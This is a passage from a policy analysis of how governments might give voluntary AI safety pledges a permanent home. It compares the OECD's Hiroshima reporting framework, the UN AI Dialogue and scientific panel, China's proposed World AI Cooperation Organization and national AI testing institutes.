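One objection to this evidence is that governments give offices to the organisations they care about. If so, political support explains both the large staff and the long life, and adding staff to a series without that support would not save it. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this objection without taking a side, and claim only that large secretariats are associated with survival.

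The International Solar Alliance shows why it is hard to separate the effect of a permanent office from that of a committed host. India and France launched the alliance at the Paris climate conference in 2015, and it has become one of the most successful COP initiatives at attracting members, with over 121 participating countries. It has its own treaty and a secretariat in India, which may have helped it last. But India also wanted the alliance enough to host the secretariat and keep recruiting members.

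One of Gray's several replies to the objection is that governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for a body they expected to fail. This answers the suspicion that governments set up organisations to fail, but many governments are sincere but lukewarm.

A better reply is the case of the Caribbean Community, whose founders put its secretariat in Georgetown to honour Guyana's prime minister. Guyana was then about as prosperous as its neighbours. It later became one of the poorest countries in the region, crime in the capital rose, and the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. This decline came after the founders chose the location, so their level of commitment cannot explain why it became harder to hire good people. But this is one case, and members that cared more could have moved the office or paid better salaries.

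Gray's measure of autonomy is more open to the objection because it records what staff do in practice, and governments that value an organisation are more likely to let its staff act.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where a powerful supporter withdraws, because an office that only reflected that country's support should then decline. Debre and Dijkstra describe how UNESCO's staff led the response to the budget crisis after the United States stopped paying in 2011. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees campaigned for other governments to give more after it lost American money in 2018. An organisation without staff could not have responded in either of these ways.

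They still needed other governments to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations, partly because the remaining members may band together. That explanation fits the climate talks as well as the permanent office does, since both the secretariat and nearly 200 governments carried on without the United States.

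Political support and a permanent office may also work in sequence. A government that cares about a subject can set up an office while in power, and the office can keep asking for pledges after an election brings in a government that doesn't care. Obama's government and its partners did roughly this for the Open Government Partnership in 2011. Biden's government had more than three years to do the same for the Summit for Democracy but did not, leaving 750 commitments with no one to collect them. If this account is right, support has to be strong only at the beginning, though somebody must keep paying the staff. Neither statistical study can test this properly without a yearly measure of how much governments cared about each organisation.

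## What permanent home could AI pledges have, and who opposes one?

Governments could give the AI pledges a permanent home by setting up an office for the summit series or by handing the job to an organisation that already has staff. They have not set up an office, but an existing organisation has taken on part of the job. Several of the companies that made promises in Seoul now also report on their safety practices to an international organisation in Paris, regardless of who hosts the next summit.

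### Three sizes of office

The January 2025 memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* compares three formats for a secretariat. Under light coordination, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with a small working group or a troika, as in the G7 and the G20. This is cheap and leaves the host free to respond to events, but it becomes harder to manage as more countries join. In the hybrid format, a small core team stays from summit to summit, while each host adds its own staff and still shapes the event. A formal secretariat has its own budget and answers to no single host. It offers the most continuity and can follow up on earlier pledges with some authority, but governments would first have to negotiate an agreement to create it or find an organisation to house it.

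The memo recommends the core team, since governments could start with a few people and add more only if the work grew. It also proposes changes to the series itself, without which the team would have little to do:

- A core group of leading AI countries would run the series. The memo suggests 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union.
- This group would choose each host two years ahead. Regions would take turns, and core countries within a region would bid.
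- A troika of hosts would plan together.
- Each summit would have two tracks. On the first, the core group and the leading companies would discuss advanced AI, following an agenda planned several years ahead. On the second, the host would choose the subjects.
- Between the yearly summits, there would be a smaller technical meeting, partly to track progress on earlier promises.

If governments had worked this way in 2024, the core team could have recorded the sixteen companies' promises in May and asked about them at a smaller meeting that autumn. The first track in Paris would have had a place for the frameworks, and France could still have held its Cultural Weekend.

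The memo names no fallback venue, though the previous or next host could presumably step in. It also doesn't specify who would judge a company's framework. Officials from the core group would be an awkward choice, because several of their governments badly want a domestic AI company to succeed.

The summits began before any founding agreement, which Velasco and colleagues call a "reverse" path, so governments still have to settle who belongs, who pays and what the staff may do. Agreeing on this has become harder since the memo came out. Bletchley had 28 countries, while 90 endorsed the New Delhi text, and most of those would have to accept a place outside the core group.

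Thirty people signed the memo, including two employees of Google DeepMind and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they don't all back every recommendation. So some experts in the West, in China and in at least one company support a permanent structure. The signatures don't show that governments support one, and according to the memo, governments' sustained political will matters more than any particular design.

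### The advice governments took

Under the memo's timetable, governments would name the hosts of the next three summits and start setting up the secretariat by about July 2025. Over the following six months, they would settle the membership, get successive hosts to plan together and write standard handover procedures.

Governments followed the advice on hosts, but late. They confirmed Switzerland only in February 2026, 16 months before its summit. The United Arab Emirates also announced it would host in 2028, although *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) still described that as unconfirmed in April. By July, the update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* listed announced hosts through 2028.

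The memo's rules would have excluded Switzerland, because only members of the core group could bid and Switzerland is not on the suggested list of members. But the memo also says that hosts should be neutral enough to attract all the major AI powers, and Switzerland fits that description better than most of the countries on the list.

The update again argues for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits, which suggests that governments have not adopted them. The summit series now has some contact with the UN, which the memo also recommended. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, spoke at the UN's first AI dialogue in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). This contact looks improvised, though. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva,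 what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) says that New Delhi set the stage for the UN meeting "whether intentionally or not".

So governments took the part of the advice that brings prestige to hosts and left the parts that would bind later ones. Outsiders have tried to make up for what was left out. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, planned regular calls from spring 2026 to pass recommendations to the Swiss. Before the Paris summit, Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* had suggested working groups that carry over from one summit to the next, but France and India each set up their own.

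Some supporters of the New Delhi agenda also want continuity. Hickok and colleagues, who work on digital rights, want the needs of poorer countries to stay at the centre and fear that Geneva will drop them. They complain that the series has no central secretariat and no way to track whether anyone keeps their pledges. Safety researchers made much the same complaint after Paris. Each host can drop the previous host's themes, which eventually disappoints almost everyone.

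### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, comes closest to a working home for AI pledges. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 produced the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies followed the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

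The questionnaire covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, security and incident management. A company can submit its answers at any time, and the OECD invites it to update them every year. The OECD publishes each report in full but does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" it first. Its staff later analyze the reports as a group, much as the climate secretariat does with NDCs.

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, as of 19 November. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, a respectable share for a voluntary exercise with no penalty for not reporting. The AI summits have nothing comparable for the Seoul commitments.

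The G7 rotates its host every year, so these figures also give a rough idea of what permanent staff can do. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September anyway. (France, which held the presidency, had helped relaunch the questionnaire in May, so the process was not exactly abandoned.)

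The timing of the reports resembles that of the climate pledges. On 4 May 2026 the number of reports was still 25, the same as the previous year, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. More came after the relaunch set a cut-off of 1 September for the next analysis. That cut-off has apparently been extended, because OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from late November, gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for inclusion.

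Some organisations have been slow to deliver. OECD (2026) names more than 50 that pledged at the relaunch to complete the new questionnaire, but by 19 November only about 20 of them appeared on the list of reports. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, pledged in May and was not yet on the list. It has until January to be included in the analysis. One advantage of having a single office keep both lists is that anyone can check which organisations have reported.

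OECD staff interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report and found that their reasons for taking part depended on whom they wanted to reach. Visibility with international bodies was one attraction. Overlap with European law may be another, since it lets companies reuse some of their work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety group, which found that 80 per cent of the questions concern matters that EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those align at least partly. A company that has already prepared its EU paperwork therefore has a head start on about 46 per cent of all the questions.

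The framework has serious limits as a home for the Seoul pledges. Its questions cover the Hiroshima code, so a company can submit a full report without saying whether it kept the promises it made in Seoul. The 2026 reporters include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the Paris transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD redesigned the form to attract smaller organisations, so a rising total is weak evidence about the handful of developers whose models could be dangerous. Eligibility also depends on the country where an organisation is based, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and no Chinese company is on the list.

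### The UN's two mandates

China belongs to the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. A General Assembly resolution mandates the Dialogue but provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel presented its first report to the Dialogue. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. For the same reason, the panel would be unlikely to grade companies' safety frameworks.

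Unless the General Assembly acts, the panel will keep producing reports after the Dialogue, the meeting that receives them, has ended. An obvious time to extend the Dialogue is the New York session, which coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to create the Dialogue.

Even a permanent Dialogue might not put company safety pledges high on its agenda. The organisers spent six months consulting before Geneva and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Since governments decide what the UN does, safety pledges could easily rank below access and development, as they did in New Delhi.

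### China's new organisation

China is following the usual order, in which the agreement comes first and the meetings come later. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and at the 2026 conference 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues report that its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

The organisation is likely to have members, a seat and presumably staff before it asks anyone for pledges. But Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and its declared purpose does not include reviewing safety pledges. It might still suit the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, because they have no access to the OECD's questionnaire and already make safety pledges through a state-backed alliance at home. American companies are very unlikely to report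 to an office in Shanghai.

### Institutes that can test a model

The OECD publishes companies' reports about themselves, which a government AI institute can check by running the companies' models. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes around the Bletchley summit, and in Seoul governments announced plans for an international network. In January 2025 the network's members were the European Union's AI Office and institutes or similar bodies from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. China was not a member.

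The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. But its future role is unclear. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme, led by other agencies, that gives the government up to 30 days' access to new models. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would connect to the centre's tests or run alongside them.

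Velasco argues that the summits should build their agenda around the institutes' work. The institutes would supply expertise, and the summits would help them agree on common tests and share data. This would give the summits technically competent reviewers, which no other candidate offers. But each institute answers to its own government, which may prefer to withhold an embarrassing result about a domestic company.

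The table sets the four candidates against the five tasks of a home.

| Body | Next date | Fallback venue | Agenda carried over | Register of pledges | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's Hiroshima framework | Yearly updates invited, with a cut-off for each analysis | Not needed, because companies report online | A standing questionnaire | Public list of reports and of organisations that promised one | Analysis of the reports as a group, without checking them first |
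| UN Dialogue and panel | One more session, in May 2027 | None named | Broad themes, with little on company pledges | None for companies | Scientific evidence, without verdicts |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Still being set up | Probably Shanghai | Still being set up | None yet | None yet |
| Network of AI institutes | None for pledges | None for pledges | Shared work on research and testing | None | Members can test the models themselves |

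Governments could divide the tasks. Under the New Delhi company commitments, firms are already expected to report through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. A future host could ask them to report on the Seoul promises the same way, perhaps through an extra page of questions about thresholds and pauses. The institutes could check a few of the answers. The summits would then only need to set the date, arrange a fallback and put the results on the agenda, which a core team of a few people could handle.

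### Would leaders still come?

Hosts have the most to lose from a permanent home. Leaders come because another leader has invited them personally, chosen subjects they want to talk about and given them a public platform. They would not fly to Geneva to hear officials review company paperwork. More than 20 heads of state went to New Delhi, along with the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Five months later, the UN held a meeting with a formal mandate and invited every country, but the American speaker was an adviser from the White House science office. If a permanent office made the AI summits more like the UN meeting, leaders might stop coming, which would give executives less reason to attend. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* warns that too much structure could destroy the political will on which the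 series depends.

COP hosts work under far heavier rules, yet Turkey and Australia spent months competing to become one. A host that controls the second track, its guest list and the opening ceremony has plenty of room to show off. The memo also gives reasons to doubt that flexibility alone explains the high attendance, since the British and French leaders worked hard to secure it. And the low rank of the American speaker in Geneva may have had more to do with Washington's dislike of the UN than with the format.

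A harder problem is that leaders might attend only the host's track and leave the pledge review to officials. That may be acceptable if each company sends somebody senior enough to answer questions, which is more likely if the leaders are in the same building.

### An office can have favourites

The people who draft an agenda and decide which late reports to chase have some power, and they may use it to please the government that houses them or the donor who pays them. Velasco and colleagues list influence by the host among the drawbacks of a full secretariat. This is a concern for the AI pledges because many of the likely host governments have an AI company to protect. An office in Paris would have to chase Mistral for late reports, and one in Abu Dhabi would have to chase G42. The richest potential sponsors are the AI companies, and a registrar that depends on their donations would be worse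 than having no registrar.

Keeping the office cheap can reduce the risk. Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If each member cost 200,000 francs a year, a core team of ten would cost 2 million a year, about a third of the summit's budget. A few governments could share that cost and refuse company money.

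The other safeguard is to give staff little discretion, as governments did with the climate secretariat. But such an office could never announce that a company's framework is inadequate. Outside groups such as METR and SaferAI would have to keep doing that, though they would have better records to work from.

### Washington, Beijing and the countries in between

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel. An office that either country shunned would miss much of what it was meant to monitor. The existing offices are split between the two countries. According to the memo, housing a secretariat at the OECD could damage trust because China is not a member. An American official told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

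The United States and China both support some international arrangements. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that coordinates AI and computer chip supply chains, and it had 24 signatories by the following summer. At the group's second summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on promoting AI growth. China has its new organisation. Each government seems mainly to oppose arrangements that it does not lead or that its rival might come to control, so a compromise on a single office looks unlikely.

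But the safety pledges belong to companies, which can report without their governments joining anything. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all submitted Hiroshima reports in 2026, the same year Washington kept its distance from the UN Dialogue. The American government also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is entirely voluntary, so it might tolerate a register with no power to forbid anything. The arrangement would still depend on the White House, because most American companies would probably stop reporting if it told them to.

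That reply doesn't work for China, because Chinese companies need an office they are allowed to use. Two registers could use the same questions, so that readers could compare a report from Zhipu with one from Anthropic. China has shown some interest in shared methods. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations around the world to pool their tools for evaluating AI models. Still, two registers could collect only what companies chose to say. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause only if Chinese developers also stopped on verifiable terms, and a questionnaire cannot verify that they have stopped.

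Smaller countries have their own reasons to object. The memo proposes a core group of 16 members, who would sit with the leading companies. Nigeria and Brazil attended Bletchley but are not on the suggested list. Hickok and colleagues already complain of a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak and then exclude them from decisions. A core group would do something similar to whole countries. The memo argues that a small group can reach agreements that a large one cannot, and that everyone else would have the second track. Governments outside the group may well see that track as less important.

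Reviewing pledges does not require such a small group, though. Any government can read a public register, and Kenya, for example, could question a company's report without belonging to the committee that plans the agenda. Restricting membership makes more sense for negotiating new limits on advanced AI than for checking whether companies kept their promises.

### Companies are not treaty parties

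No treaty obliges a company to report, so an AI office could only send reminders, which the company could ignore. A more formal institution might even do harm. Velasco notes that the Seoul commitments could not have come from a forum centred on states, such as the G7 or G20. If governments turned the summits into an organisation with states as its members, companies would attend only as guests and would be under less pressure to make pledges.

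The Hiroshima reports are the best answer to this. They require no treaty, and most of those who reported in the first year reported again. The memo would also keep the leading companies in the first track, as observers if governments insisted that only countries could be members. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now also impose some binding requirements on the largest developers, which a summit does not.

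Bringing companies in also risks letting them supervise themselves. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency and its partners launched in July 2026, has about 44 members, including presidents, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. That mix is reasonable for a body whose priority is getting more people online, but companies should not have votes in a group that reviews their safety frameworks.

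### Is a permanent office too slow for AI?

The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow 3- to 8-fold in one year. Over five years, the interval between climate pledges, it would grow at least 380-fold (2 to the power of 60/7) and perhaps more than 30,000-fold. The second figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not hold that long. But if a company wrote a safety framework only once every five years, the framework would end up describing models far less capable than the ones the company was selling.

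This is a good argument against copying the climate timetable, but it has little bearing on whether to have a permanent office. The Paris Agreement sets the five-year cycle, and an AI agreement could set a different one. A permanent office can accept a new report in any week of the year, which a summit cannot, so a company could update its entry in a standing register whenever it released a much more capable model or changed its framework. The current summit series is slower. By the panel's figures, the tasks that agents can handle would become about 5 to 16 times longer between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

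The stronger worry is how long governments take to agree on anything new. In *After Paris*, written a week after the Paris AI summit, Perlo (2025), a policy analyst at CeSIA, compares the summit series with the climate talks and finds the precedent bleak. It took 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, and even that left the emissions cuts themselves non-binding. Perlo draws three main lessons.

The first is to act before the science is settled. Scientists had not reached a very strong consensus when the first COP met in 1995, but governments still declared their existing efforts inadequate and began negotiating tougher commitments. Experts now disagree about how dangerous AI will become, and Perlo thinks governments should likewise act without waiting to find out.

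Perlo's second lesson comes from Kyoto, where negotiators misjudged what the United States would ratify. American politicians objected to cutting emissions while China had no duty to do so. Perlo argues that leaders in both countries should learn from this because their rivalry over AI is at least as tense.

The third lesson is that speed matters. Perlo wants governments to start talks on binding agreements immediately and draft the text in advance, so that it is ready to sign if a severe risk becomes concrete.

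The first and third lessons are hard to reconcile with the second. If Kyoto failed because binding targets were politically unacceptable in the United States, a binding AI treaty would face the same obstacle, probably in a worse form. India hosted the next summit and did not open such talks. Perlo also notes that the comparison is limited because climate change did not involve the same security competition, and because emissions come from many countries while only a few control the most advanced AI. Having fewer countries involved should make a deal easier to negotiate, but the security competition makes it harder.

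Preparing a draft in advance is the most practical of Perlo's suggestions because it doesn't commit anyone to sign. But someone has to keep the draft up to date as the summit moves from Geneva to the Emirates and then to later hosts, and a host whose role ends after two days is badly placed to do that.

Setting up the office itself need not take 21 conferences. China's organisation went from a speech to a signed agreement in about a year. The OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire took even less time. The G7 committed to monitoring the code in March 2024, according to Brookings, and companies could submit reports 11 months later. China pushed hard for its organisation and invited others to join, while the G7 gave the new task to the OECD, which already had a building, a budget and staff.
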